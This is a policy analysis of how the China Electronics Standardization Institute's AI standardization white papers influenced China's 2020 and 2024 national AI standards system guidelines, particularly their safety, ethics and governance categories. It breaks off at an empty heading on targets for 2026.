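# The influence of CESI's AI white papers on China's national AI standards guidelines

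## Who writes China's AI standards, and what did the first white paper ask of them?

China's government steers the writing of technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) by issuing guidelines for a "standards system", an official classification of the standards that exist and those still to be written. Officials use it to set priorities and to stop committees from duplicating work. Five government bodies issued the first national guidelines of this kind for AI in 2020, and a second set followed in 2024. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, had already drawn up its own system in 2018, in its *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018版）* (*Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2018 Edition)*). CESI published a new edition in 2021. It is hard to establish how far the government followed CESI, because CESI also runs the offices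 of most of the committees concerned.

### The bodies and who answers to whom

The Standardization Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017), in force since 1 January 2018, puts one department of the State Council, China's cabinet, in charge of standards work nationwide and has each ministry manage the standards in its own field. That department is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its English edition of CESI (2018) that SAC belongs to the market regulator, a ministry-level agency, while CESI is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, influences standards mainly through the cybersecurity committee, TC260.

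Technical committees do most of the drafting. Each needs SAC's approval and is not a separate legal entity, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for would-be members. A national committee has at least 25 members, who plan, draft and review the standards of one field. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) listed TC260 and SAC/TC 28/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the information technology committee, among the key players in AI.

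TC 28 set up that subcommittee in April 2020. It is the Chinese counterpart of the AI subcommittee that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC run together, which is also numbered SC 42. Zhao (2020), writing for SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reported that SAC and MIIT jointly lead TC 28, that CESI holds the subcommittee's secretariat, and that the subcommittee's work includes risk management, trustworthiness and governance. SAC and MIIT still lead TC 28 together. SAC's head, Deng Zhiyong, and an MIIT vice minister, Xiong Jijun, set out the committee's priorities at its plenary in May 2026, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

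SAC also founded TC260, according to SESEC, but a CAC official chairs it. SESEC's *TC260 Organized its First Standards Week of 2025 in Suzhou,Jiangsu Province* (2025) names Wang Jingtao as both the committee's chair and a deputy director of the CAC. CESI is again the secretariat, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

The National AI Standardization General Working Group drafts the plans, policies and standards system for AI, and coordinates which committee takes which standard. SAC approved it in January 2018, together with an expert advisory group. CESI's white paper of the same month explained that the group was needed because several committees had an interest in AI, but each kept to its own field and nobody planned the work as a whole. China Electronics News reported that the group had 93 full and 164 corresponding members by August 2020. CESI also holds this group's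 secretariat, and CESI's president, Yang Xudong, presented the group's work in July 2025 (SESEC, 2025).

CESI answers to MIIT and also handles administrative work for three bodies in SAC's committee structure. These two roles make it harder to interpret similarities between texts. If a passage in the government's guidelines matches one in a CESI white paper, officials may have borrowed it, or the same people may have worked on both.

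MIIT has since added a technical committee for AI, MIIT/TC01, that answers to it alone. MIIT announced the committee, its first for AI, at the end of December 2024, as Xinhua reported in *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025). MIIT/TC01 writes standards for industrial sectors, whereas SC 42 works on national ones. According to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, the committee shows a clear ambition to lead.

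### What force each kind of document has

A white paper contains research and proposals and has no legal force. CESI presented its first one as an "initial link" between AI technology, industry and standardization, and expected to keep revising it.

Guidelines for a standards system carry the authority of the ministries that sign them but direct the people who plan and write standards. CSET, which translated MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), notes that the guide governs how China develops standards for AI and its applications. Such guidelines sort and schedule standards and leave the technical requirements to the standards themselves, so a company's product cannot be tested against them.

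China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. SAC issues the recommended ones, which the state encourages companies to adopt but does not require. Companies must by law disclose which standards they apply, however, and a company whose product falls short of a standard it has declared is liable to its customers under civil law. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) goes further, arguing that China's domestic standards act like regulation because auditors can hold companies to them even when they are not legally binding.

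Mandatory national standards cover health, life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. The responsible ministry proposes the standard and organises the drafting, SAC checks that it falls within one of these areas, and the State Council approves it or delegates approval. Once it is approved, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails the standard. Offenders have the violation entered in their credit record and can be prosecuted in the worst cases.

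The difference now matters for AI. SESEC reported that in spring 2026 TC260 was preparing two mandatory standards, one for AI services that imitate human companions and one for AI agents, software that uses other tools to carry out tasks for a user. The CAC had proposed the standard for agents. Some of the companies and experts involved objected that "agent" had no settled definition yet and that binding rules this early could hold back innovation.

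### The documents from 2017 to 2024

- **July 2017:** the State Council released *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).
- **December 2017:** MIIT issued its action plan for the AI industry for 2018 to 2020, which SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021) dates to the 14th.
- **January 2018:** CESI published the 2018 White Paper, launching it at the founding meeting of the General Working Group.
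- **October 2019:** a TC260 working group, with CESI first in the list of authors, completed the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), or 2019 Security White Paper.
- **August 2020:** SAC, the CAC, MIIT and the ministries for planning and for science published the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020), or 2020 Guidelines.
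- **July 2021:** CESI published the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), or 2021 White Paper, partly to put the 2020 Guidelines into practice.
- **July 2024:** MIIT, the CAC, SAC and the planning ministry published the 2024 Guidelines, on the 2nd of the month according to Porylo, in *China Aims For AI Standards By 2026*.
- **September 2024:** TC260 issued its AI Safety Governance Framework.

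The two plans of 2017 limit how much of the later guidelines can be credited to CESI. The State Council had already called for AI standards on cybersecurity and privacy protection, alongside common foundations, interoperability and industrial applications, and had named security and traceability among the principles to follow. MIIT's action plan had a similar list, with "safety and privacy" as one item, plus a system for evaluating AI products. The 2018 White Paper quotes both passages. A security category in later guidelines could therefore have come from the State Council's plan alone. But neither list of standards includes ethics, which CESI put next to safety in one of the six categories of its own system.

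### Who wrote the 2018 White Paper, and why the hurry

The white paper's title page lists CESI as the compiler and SAC's second industrial department as the "guidance unit", and in the preface CESI also credits guidance from MIIT's science and technology department. Neither mentions the CAC. Thirty institutions took part. Twenty-one were companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Most of the rest were universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ding and colleagues pointed out that the participants did not include civil society groups of the kind that were leading the same discussion in the United States.

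CESI argued that China should move quickly on AI standards because no country yet had a lead. It conceded that China lagged well behind developed countries in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. But standards work was in its infancy everywhere, no country had a complete system, and China was "basically on the same starting line" as the rest of the world, in CSET's translation. CESI warned that a country that waited might lose the chance to take the "commanding heights". It also noted that the United States, the European Union and Japan had included standards in their own AI programmes.

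A country that leads in setting standards gains mostly money and influence. Ding and colleagues explained that the money comes from patents. When a standard builds on a company's patented technology, everyone who makes equipment to that standard owes the company royalties. Beijing wanted influence because the internet's global rules had taken shape without Chinese representatives, and it did not want that to happen again. CESI acted on this quickly, and in April 2018 its vice president, Sun Wenlong, led the Chinese delegation that presented the white paper at the first meeting of the international committee SC 42, in Beijing. The Americans won the contest for the committee's secretariat, and a senior director at Huawei became the committee's chair.

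In August 2026, eight years on, MIIT put the number of key AI standards that China had developed at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). In November, the Southern Metropolis Daily counted 78 international AI standards whose drafting China leads, in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). These counts of output don't show whether foreign companies build to the standards, and the commercial advantage would have to come from that adoption.

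### Safety, ethics and privacy in section 3.3

CESI's discussion of safety begins with autonomy. Once switched on, an AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may be unable to predict the risks. CESI contrasted this with nuclear threats, which require large, costly facilities that a state can watch, whereas anyone with the skills can build an AI product anywhere, outsiders cannot trace how the program runs, and its spread is hard to control. CESI therefore concluded that the old methods of control would not work and that regulators had to address the ethics of the systems themselves.

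The section's best-known demand is that those who design an AI system make sure its goals agree with the interests and ethics of most humans, because what the system pursues depends on its initial settings. It should then make relatively safe decisions even in circumstances its designers did not anticipate. This is recognisably what researchers now call the alignment problem, but CESI offered no method for finding out what most humans want and no test of whether a system's goals comply. CESI's more practical proposal was to spell out the legal rights and duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and end users. Because these parties may live in different countries with different rules, it also wanted China to promote a common set of principles and standards for the whole world.

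The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from attack, so translators have to choose between the two English words. Ding (2018), in *Translation*, used "safety" for the section heading and "security assurance requirements" for the duties just described. CSET used "safety" in section 3.3 and "security" in the name of the matching standards category. An English reader could easily mistake these for two subjects.

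CESI set out two ethical principles. The principle of human interests makes human welfare the ultimate goal of AI, which includes respecting human rights, benefiting people and the natural environment, and reducing technical and social risks. CESI gives the example of a university that trains an algorithm on its past admissions decisions in order to assess applicants. If those decisions discriminated by gender, the algorithm picks up the discrimination from the data and may make it worse with each round of calculation. The bias becomes permanent unless somebody corrects it. CESI notes that the bias may have entered the records by accident.

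The principle of liability requires clear responsibility at two stages. During development, the developers or their department must be accountable. Once the system is in use, there must be reasonable rules for liability and compensation. Ding and colleagues listed four principles in the white paper, but in the Chinese text the remaining two are parts of this one. Transparency applies during development. People should know how and why a system reached a particular decision, since otherwise they cannot say who is at fault. CESI gives the example of explaining a neural network's output. The sources of the data should also be open, because a data set that looks sound can still contain hidden prejudice. CESI also asked developers to watch for harm that arises when several AI systems work together, an unusual concern for January 2018.

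The other part, "consistency of rights and responsibilities", applies to commercial use. Companies should keep records of necessary business data and accept supervision of their algorithms and review of their applications. In return, they may protect their core parameters as intellectual property or trade secrets. This conflicts with transparency, because any full account of a neural network's output includes its parameters. CESI did not resolve the conflict, but it acknowledged that engineers tended to ignore ethical questions and that companies had yet to balance secrecy against openness.

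The white paper was even more candid about privacy. AI can infer things from public data that a person never agreed to reveal, and it can use one person's data to infer facts about friends, relatives and colleagues. Consent when data is collected therefore protects people too little, and CESI wanted laws and standards to directly regulate the use of data, including such inferences. It also warned that government departments and individual officials might misuse the personal data that AI lets them gather easily.

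These pages are mostly about policy and law, and the drafters knew that standards for safety and ethics tend to lag behind the technology. Their firmest request to the standards bodies, in a later chapter on which AI standards are needed, is that any system that directly affects human safety should have standards and be assessed before it is widely used.

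## What did the 2020 Guidelines take from the white papers?

Chapter 5 of CESI's 2018 White Paper sorts the standards AI would need into six parts. The 2020 Guidelines, which MIIT and four other bodies issued two and a half years later, have eight parts, lettered A to H. The Guidelines split two of CESI's parts in two and keep the rest with smaller changes.

### From six parts to eight

| 2018 White Paper | 2020 Guidelines | Main change |
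|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | A. Basic general-purpose standards | "Data" is no longer a separate heading |
| B. Platforms and support | B. Supporting technology and products; C. Basic software and hardware platforms | Split in two |
| C. Key technologies | D. Key general-purpose technologies; E. Key field technologies | Split in two, with new technologies |
| D. Products and services | F. Products and services | Same four headings in the same order |
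| E. Applications | G. Industry applications | Sixteen industries instead of twelve |
| F. Safety and ethics | H. Safety and ethics | Six security headings and one for ethics |

CESI had grouped chips, cloud computing and big data under platforms and support. The Guidelines moved chips to a new part C, along with system software and development frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build and train models. The Guidelines also divided CESI's key technologies by how widely each applies. Machine learning went into part D, for techniques that any application may need. Language processing, computer vision, biometrics, virtual reality and human-computer interaction went into part E. Speech recognition, which CESI had treated as a kind of human-computer interaction, got its own heading in part E.

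Part D also has four headings that CESI's classification lacked: knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things), pattern recognition, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. CESI had described knowledge graphs in its survey of AI technologies but given them no category. The State Council had named brain-inspired and quantum computing as research topics in its 2017 plan, so the plan is a more likely source for those two than CESI.

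The Guidelines added education, commerce, energy, public security and gaming to CESI's list of industries, and dropped its category for health and elderly care. They also dropped its "data" heading, which covered standards for the format, labelling and quality of training data. The Guidelines cover training data under machine learning instead.

The Chinese text of the 2020 Guidelines shares many sentences with CESI's chapter 5. These are better evidence of borrowing than shared categories, since any classification of AI standards has to cover subjects such as chips and robots. The two definitions of product and service standards differ by one character, a different word for "and". On government services, both documents list data sharing, joint working and open government information, in that order. On agriculture, both list sensors, a low-power wireless network, models for predicting pests,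 and interfaces for data platforms. CESI had also named three problems facing smart cars, and the Guidelines list the same three as subjects for standards: sensors that work together, communication inside and between vehicles, and the security of connected cars.

One of the longest matches between the two documents is an identical list of standards for service robots, ranging from hardware interfaces and safe use to operating systems and cloud platforms. It is weaker evidence that the Guidelines drew on the white paper than its length suggests, because in both documents the list follows a reference to the government's separate guidelines for robot standards. CESI and the later drafters may each have copied it from there.

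CESI placed safety and ethics at the far right of its diagram, running through all the other parts, to provide safety standards and support the development of AI. The 2020 Guidelines keep this position but change the end of the sentence that introduces safety and ethics, so that the purpose is to build a "compliance system" for AI.

### The targets for 2021 and 2023

The Guidelines gave the standards bodies until 2021 to settle the overall design of the standards system and how the standards relate to one another. The bodies also had to finish preparatory research by then on more than 20 key standards, including some on ethics.

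The 2020 Guidelines called for a first version of the standards system by 2023, with priority for standards on data, algorithms, systems and services. They also gave priority to ten industries: manufacturing, transport, finance, security, home furnishing, elderly care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice. "Security" here translates *anfang* (安防), which refers to the trade in cameras, alarms and similar protection, not the safety of AI itself.

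The Guidelines' 2023 target also included a public platform for testing and verifying standards. The last chapter of CESI's 2018 White Paper had recommended a public platform for testing whether products conform to standards. That chapter also called for stronger "top-level design", a phrase that appears in the Guidelines' first target. But the phrase is common in Chinese policy documents, so the testing platform is better evidence that the Guidelines drew on the White Paper.

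### Six security headings from 2019

CESI's plans for safety standards lacked detail in 2018, and it did not divide the safety and ethics part into headings. CESI noted that existing standards dealt mostly with biometrics, self-driving cars, data security and privacy, and that few concerned the safety of AI itself. It wanted research on a reference architecture, risks, ethical design and evaluation. Yet its list of 31 urgently needed standards included only one under safety, on monitoring the security situation, and none on ethics.

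The detail in category H came from the 2019 Security White Paper, which TC260 officially released on 27 December 2019, according to SESEC, seven months before the date on the Guidelines. The paper, written by CESI and 28 other institutions, identifies which standards were needed by analysing the risks, the state of existing standards and the 2018 White Paper's "division of AI modules". It sorts security standards under six headings.

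| Heading | 2019 Security White Paper | 2020 Guidelines, category H |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Terms, reference architecture, basic requirements | The same three |
| Data, algorithms and models | Dataset security, privacy, trustworthy models | Data security, privacy, trustworthy models |
| Technology and systems | Open-source frameworks, security engineering, computing facilities, security technology | The same four |
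| Management and services | Risk management, supply chains, operations, service capability | The same four |
| Testing and evaluation | Models, systems, application risk, indicators | The same, plus service platforms and data security |
| Products and applications | Self-driving cars, smart door locks, smart speakers, risk control, customer service | The same, without self-driving cars |

The six headings come in the same order in both documents, as do nearly all the items under them. The same company translated both into English, so shared English wording is weak evidence of borrowing, but the order and choice of items don't depend on the translator.

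The product examples are the clearest sign that the Guidelines drew on the white papers. The Guidelines list smart door locks, speakers, risk control and customer service in the same order as the 2019 white paper. They also give the same reason for choosing them, which is that these fields have mature applications, wide use or urgent security needs. Smart door locks are an odd choice for a national AI plan, but they made sense for TC260, which was already preparing a standard for them to deal with forged fingerprints, remote control by attackers and "Tesla coil" attacks.

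Self-driving cars were first in the 2019 list but are missing from category H. The drafters may have left them out to avoid duplication, since smart vehicles have a heading in part F and the government had separate guidelines for connected cars.

A second list also carried over. The 2019 authors named seven standards to write first:

- a security reference framework
- dataset security
- the security of data labelling
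- the trustworthiness of machine learning models
- the security of open-source frameworks
- a guide to secure applications
- requirements for security services

All seven subjects are among the priorities for category H, with slight changes in name. The 2020 Guidelines add others, such as the handling of anonymous user data and guidelines for supply chains.

### What happened to the principles

The 2019 paper set out three principles before classifying anything. "Human orientation" means that AI should aim at human well-being and protect people's dignity, rights and freedoms. "Parity of authority and responsibility" holds designers and operators responsible for the results of their systems and calls for accurate records, audits and remedies. "Classification" allows different standards depending on a technology's maturity and the security its use requires.

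They also listed eight attributes of a secure AI system. Confidentiality, integrity, availability and controllability come from ordinary cybersecurity. CESI and its co-authors argued that these were no longer enough, and added three to address new dangers: fairness for biased algorithms, transparency for "black box" models, and robustness for models that fail on unusual input. The eighth attribute is privacy.

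Of the eight attributes, controllability has the name closest to current worries about advanced AI. It means the ability to control AI assets so that nobody abuses AI, intentionally or not. It includes predictability and verifiability, meaning that a system keeps records and that people can test whether it works. This is mainly about people misusing AI, whereas AI safety researchers who write about loss of control usually mean a system that its operators can no longer direct. A warning elsewhere that a system which keeps learning after its release may become hard to predict touches on that second problem. The formal definition of AI security names the other seven attributes but omits controllability, which suggests uncertainty about how much weight it should carry.

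Category H contains none of the three principles. Privacy and the trustworthiness of models remain as headings. In 2019 the trustworthiness heading explicitly covered robustness, explanations of a model's output and algorithmic bias. The Guidelines give only the heading, so a committee working from them alone would not know that it included bias and explanations. Fairness and controllability do not appear in category H.

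This is defensible. The priorities for category H include "Basic security principles and requirements", so the drafters may have expected a later standard to contain the principles.

That defence is weaker for ethics. The Guidelines' preamble lists ethics among the areas where standards should play a "leading role", and the 2021 target includes it. Yet the table of 63 kinds of standards has only one entry for ethics, compared with six for security and privacy. The ethics entry covers requirements that arise when AI services disturb traditional morality and the legal order. Research is to concentrate on "special industries" such as healthcare, transport and emergency rescue, though the summary of priorities that follows omits transport.

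The ethics entry may also owe something to the 2019 Security White Paper, which discussed AI's effect on social ethics and written law, and who should bear responsibility if AI misdiagnosed a patient or a self-driving car caused an accident. That would explain why the entry names healthcare and transport, though the passage does not mention emergency rescue, the third industry named. The White Paper also recommended that China develop general ethical principles for AI, beginning with discrimination by algorithms, and put them into effect through standards. CESI's two ethical principles of 2018, human interests and liability, were similarly general. The Guidelines adopted neither the 2018 principles nor the 2019 recommendation, and treated ethics as a problem for a few unusual industries. An algorithm that sorts job applicants or loan requests would fall outside all three.

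### Who drafted the Guidelines?

The most direct evidence comes from CESI's 2021 White Paper, which introduces the Guidelines and then states that CESI leads the AI standards system. It adds that CESI relied on the General Working Group to bring in companies, universities, research institutes and users to help prepare the system. This matches the group's founding task. However, CESI was describing its own importance, and "the AI standards system" could instead mean the version in the white paper. The five bodies that issued the Guidelines did not name any drafters.

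Two smaller facts support this. The Chinese text of the 2020 Guidelines circulated in August 2020 with a credit to MIIT's science and technology department, which had also guided the 2018 White Paper. The 2019 Security White Paper lists at least six authors whose names also appear among the contributors to the 2021 White Paper. Some of these could be different people whose names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, but it looks as though the same group of specialists worked on AI standards throughout.

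Three weeks after the Guidelines came out, SESEC described their framework as "a significant improvement and refinement" of the one CESI had proposed. SESEC did not describe the drafting process, so this is a judgement about how similar the two frameworks are.

However, the Guidelines never cite a white paper. They refer to the State Council's 2017 plan and to the guidelines for robot standards. Both are official documents, so the lack of a reference to CESI may only reflect official drafting habits. A stronger reason to doubt the white papers' influence is that CESI and the government were both following the 2017 plan, which had its own list of needed standards. The Guidelines name the plan as a basis for their choice of industries.

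The labels partly support this objection. CESI had called its first part "foundations" (基础) and its fifth "applications" (应用). The Guidelines call them "basic common" standards (基础共性, which CSET translates as "basic general purpose") and "industry applications" (行业应用). Both new labels are the State Council's terms, so renaming CESI's categories sometimes brought the Guidelines closer to the plan.

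But the plan's short list of subjects cannot explain the six security headings, the order of the items under them, or the door locks.

Part of the overlap may instead come from work that the standards bodies had already begun. In 2018 CESI proposed a standard for rating the maturity of AI services. The China Electronics Standardization Association, an industry body, had issued one by the end of 2019, and the Guidelines then made the same subject a priority. The smart door locks fit this pattern. In such cases the white papers and the Guidelines both record what the committees were doing, so the overlap need not mean that the white papers influenced the Guidelines.

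The classification of security standards in category H almost certainly came from the 2019 Security White Paper or from the people who wrote it. It is much harder to tell whether officials chose CESI's proposals or CESI's staff reused their own material.

### The 2021 White Paper

By July 2021, when CESI published its second general white paper, the Guidelines were influencing the white papers instead. CESI wrote in the preface that the new edition built on the one from 2018 and put the Guidelines into effect. It replaced its own six parts with the government's eight, keeping the same letters and headings as the Guidelines. The General Working Group and TC 28's AI subcommittee, both with CESI as secretariat, now provided the guidance instead of SAC's second industrial department.

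The new edition included an appendix listing 215 standards that Chinese bodies had issued, approved, researched or planned. SESEC had pointed out that the table in the Guidelines described 63 kinds of standards without listing any that already existed or were in preparation. CESI expected the standards system to guide new projects for the next two years. To prevent contradictions, it had checked the system against the government's guidelines for smart manufacturing, robots and connected vehicles, and it referred to those guidelines directly where the subjects overlapped.

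CESI followed the Guidelines closely on ethics. Its description of category H repeats the six security headings and then mentions ethical standards "involving traditional morality and legal order", without the principles of 2018 or 2019. CESI also included a table of 15 example standards from industry associations. One concerns models for assessing risk and another visual privacy, but none is about ethics. Elsewhere in the paper, CESI remarked that European countries were "more concerned" about ethical risks.

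CESI recommended a regular process for updating the classification system as new technologies and new uses of AI appeared.

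## What did the 2024 Guidelines change in safety and ethics?

The government revised its classification of AI standards in 2024, three years after CESI had recommended regular updates. The drafters cited the rapid spread of large models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots, as one reason. The 2020 edition had no heading for these models. The safety headings stayed almost the same, but "governance" replaced "ethics" in the category's title.

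### The seven parts

- **A. Basic general-purpose standards:** terms, reference architecture, testing, management and sustainability
- **B. Basic support:** data services, chips, computing equipment and software
- **C. Key technologies:** twelve, including large models, agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other body)
- **D. Intelligent products and services:** robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans and services
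- **E. Empowerment of new-style industrialisation:** AI in manufacturing, from design to marketing
- **F. Industry applications:** eleven fields, from cities and farming to healthcare and tourism
- **G. Safety and governance**

The 2024 Guidelines merged four of the eight old parts into two, B and C. The number of key technologies listed grew from eleven to twelve. SESEC's account of the draft reported growth from five to twelve, but it compared the new list with only one of the two old ones. The 2024 Guidelines also changed much of the list's content, replacing quantum computing, brain-inspired computing, pattern recognition and virtual reality with large models, agents and embodied AI.

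Part F has five fewer fields than its predecessor, partly because manufacturing now has its own part, E. The Guidelines also dropped courts and public security without giving a reason, although AI errors in those fields can seriously harm people.

### Category H becomes category G

| | 2020 Guidelines, category H | 2024 Guidelines, category G |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safety and ethics | Safety and governance |
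| Purpose | A "compliance system" for AI | Safety assurance for the industry's development |
| First branch | Security and privacy protection | Safety |
| Foundations | Yes | Yes |
| Data, algorithms and models | Yes | Yes |
| Technology and systems | Yes | Yes, with networks added |
| Management and services | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Products and applications | Yes, with examples | Yes, without examples |
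| Safety labelling | Only as a priority under data | Yes |
| Content identifiers | No | Yes |
| Second branch | Ethics | Governance |
| Robustness, reliability, traceability | Only "trustworthy models", under security | Named separately |
| Ethics | Effects on traditional morality and the legal order, mainly in special industries | Risk assessment, fairness, explainability and review across the life cycle |

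The 2024 Guidelines keep the six safety headings, which go back to the 2019 Security White Paper, in the same order but with less detail. In the 2020 edition, each heading had its own paragraph and a list of priorities, some as specific as smart door locks. The 2024 edition covers all six in one sentence, so a committee can see which subjects need standards but not which standards to write first.

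The new heading "safety labelling" (安全标注) probably concerns the people who label data or rate a model's answers, because part B of the Chinese text uses the same word, 标注, for labelling training data. The English could be misread as meaning warning labels on products. Content identifiers (内容标识) are marks showing that a text, picture or recording came from AI.

The word "privacy" does not appear in the 2024 Guidelines, although in 2020 it was in both the preamble and the title of the security branch. The data security heading may be meant to cover it, and China passed laws on data security and personal information between the two versions. The omission is still striking, given how much attention CESI had paid to privacy in 2018.

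The new statement of purpose is closer to the one in CESI's 2018 white paper than to the one in the 2020 Guidelines. The 2024 Guidelines and the white paper both give the development of AI as the aim, but that aim is so common in Chinese policy that the match hardly counts as evidence of borrowing.

### Did ethics lose rank or gain substance?

Ethics clearly became less prominent in the 2024 Guidelines. It lost its own branch and no longer appears in the preamble or the targets. The Chinese word for it, 伦理, occurs four times, all in one passage on governance. Without its own heading, ethics is easier for officials to overlook when they set priorities.

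CESI's interests may also have been shifting. In slides that SESEC (2025) published, CESI described an international trend "from Trustworthiness to Emphasizing Technical Quality". The slides describe other countries' policies and came a year after the Guidelines, so they show at most what CESI was paying attention to.

The case that ethics gained substance rests on the vagueness of the 2020 entry, which no committee could easily turn into a test. The 2024 Guidelines name tasks that an organisation can carry out and an outsider can check:

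- assess the ethical risks of a system
- set technical requirements for fairness and explainability, with methods for measuring them
- submit the work to an ethical review

The safety and ethics tasks in the 2024 Guidelines apply throughout a system's life cycle and are no longer aimed at a few industries, so the fairness work now covers hiring and lending algorithms.

The 2024 edition also spells out robustness, explainability and fairness again, as the 2019 document did, but moves them from security to governance.

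For people who write standards, the gain in substance matters more than the loss of a title, but it has limits. The Guidelines do not define fairness, and the usual definitions conflict. For example, a hiring algorithm that accepts men and women at equal rates may still make more mistakes about one group. The Guidelines also still omit CESI's principle of human interests. Traceability is the closest remaining match for CESI's principle of liability, but it only helps investigators find out what went wrong and does not determine who is liable.

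In August 2026, MIIT was organising trials of ethics review and related services in several cities, according to CCTV's report on a ministry briefing that month. The ministry had also recently published an international action plan on the ethical governance of AI.

In May 2026, TC260 published its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, which put the word "ethics" back in a title. According to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), they cover personal information, automated decisions, content labelling, algorithms and intellectual property. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reported that they also call for human leadership over AI systems. But TC260 describes the guidelines as principle-based and for reference, so companies don't have to follow them.

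Safety standards are beginning to become mandatory. In 2026 SAC scheduled a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents, the first named in its notice of 29 such projects (国家标准委, 2026). Ethics has become easier to standardize since 2020, but it is still not binding.

### The January draft and the final text

MIIT's science and technology department published a draft in January 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment. The passages on safety and governance are the same in the draft and the final text, except that CSET uses "security" in one translation and "safety" in the other, so public comments did not cause the change from ethics to governance. One diagram in the translated draft still has the label "Security and ethics". If the original has the same label, the drafters probably reworked the 2020 diagram and missed this label.

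The changes made after the consultation are in other parts of the text. The final version adds a part E on industry, bringing the total from six parts to seven. It also drops the Chinese draft's target that at least 60% of projects on shared key technologies and applications result in standards. CSET's English translation misstates this target as a share of all standards.

The 2024 Guidelines also dropped the draft's proposal to make better use of the General Working Group, whose secretariat CESI holds, in building the standards system. They call only for better "technical organizations", without naming any. By then, MIIT had decided to set up its own committee. It published the plan for what became MIIT/TC01 on 1 July 2024, the day before the Guidelines appeared online. SESEC reported that the secretariat would go to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),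 another research institute under MIIT. The timing suggests that the ministry did not want to tie the new system to a group run from CESI's offices, but nobody involved has confirmed this.

Accounts differ on who issued the final version. SESEC named MIIT, the CAC and SAC, but evidently left out the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry. CSET's translation, made from the copy on the central government's website, lists all four. Global Times' *China ramps up standardized system construction for AI industry* (2024) also counted four departments, including the planning ministry, and cited MIIT's announcement. The news site Anue (鉅亨網) relayed the same four names from Xinhua.

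The science ministry was one of the five issuers in 2020 but not an issuer in 2024. SAC was listed first and MIIT last in 2020, and they swapped places in 2024. Chinese ministries usually list the leading body first in a joint document, so MIIT seems to have taken the lead from SAC.

### Where the new wording could have come from

The wording was already in the draft, so any source for it must date from before mid-January 2024. A TC260 working group published a new edition of the security white paper, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, in May 2023, with CESI again listed first among 20 institutions. Besides the usual attributes of cybersecurity, the white paper defined five that AI needs: reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. It called for standards to settle the definitions of these attributes and provide ways to measure them.

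The 2024 governance branch includes reliability, explainability and fairness under the same Chinese names as the white paper. The white paper also called for standards on the safety of human data labelling for generative AI, which is the most likely origin of the "safety labelling" heading. Other details suggest that the Guidelines were not copied directly. The white paper uses 健壮性 for "robustness", while the Guidelines use 鲁棒性, which imitates the sound of the English word. The white paper also did not propose standards for ethical review or ethical risk assessment.

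The paper was more sceptical about shared values than CESI had been in 2018, when it asked for systems that agree with the ethics of most humans. The paper described how developers train models on human ratings to align them with human values. But it argued that political, ethical and moral questions often have no answer that the whole world accepts, so a model with foreign values built in could threaten China's "ideological security" online. The 2024 Guidelines require ethical review but don't specify whose ethics the reviewers should apply.

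The phrase about the life cycle has an earlier parallel in *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*), which a state committee on AI governance issued in September 2021. The norms are meant to build ethics into the "full life cycle" of AI. The parallel is weak evidence, because engineers commonly speak of a system's life cycle. The norms also apply to people who write technical standards. Their six basic requirements include fairness, privacy, controllability and responsibility. CSET notes that the norms do not specify any enforcement or penalties.

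Officials were already using the term "ethical governance." In March 2022 the central offices of the Party and the State Council issued opinions on the ethical governance of science and technology, which made AI a priority. CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023), a study of AI ethics governance, appeared a month before the draft and described efforts to put ethics into practice through technology, engineering and standards. The General Working Group had also issued a guide to standards for AI ethics governance in 2023. The new title may therefore simply follow the language of the time, which weakens the case that officials meant to demote ethics.

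The Guidelines cite only two documents, the National Standardization Development Outline and the *全球人工智能治理倡议* (*Global AI Governance Initiative*) of October 2023. The Initiative calls for widely agreed governance frameworks and standards, and for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Category G includes reliability and fairness but not controllability, which the 2020 drafters had also left out.

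There is no record of a direct link between the 2024 Guidelines and a CESI white paper, but CESI's part in the drafting is better documented than for 2020. In July 2024 CCTV interviewed Dong Jian, director of CESI's information technology research centre, as a main drafter of the Guidelines. Dong said that standards for safety and governance would draw technical "red lines". CESI also hosts the secretariat of the AI subcommittee. Betty Xu of SESEC listed support for policy drafting at MIIT and the science ministry among the subcommittee's tasks, and AI governance among its priorities for 2023. CESI's staff thus helped to write the Guidelines, but it is not known whether they worked from the white papers.

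### The targets for 2026

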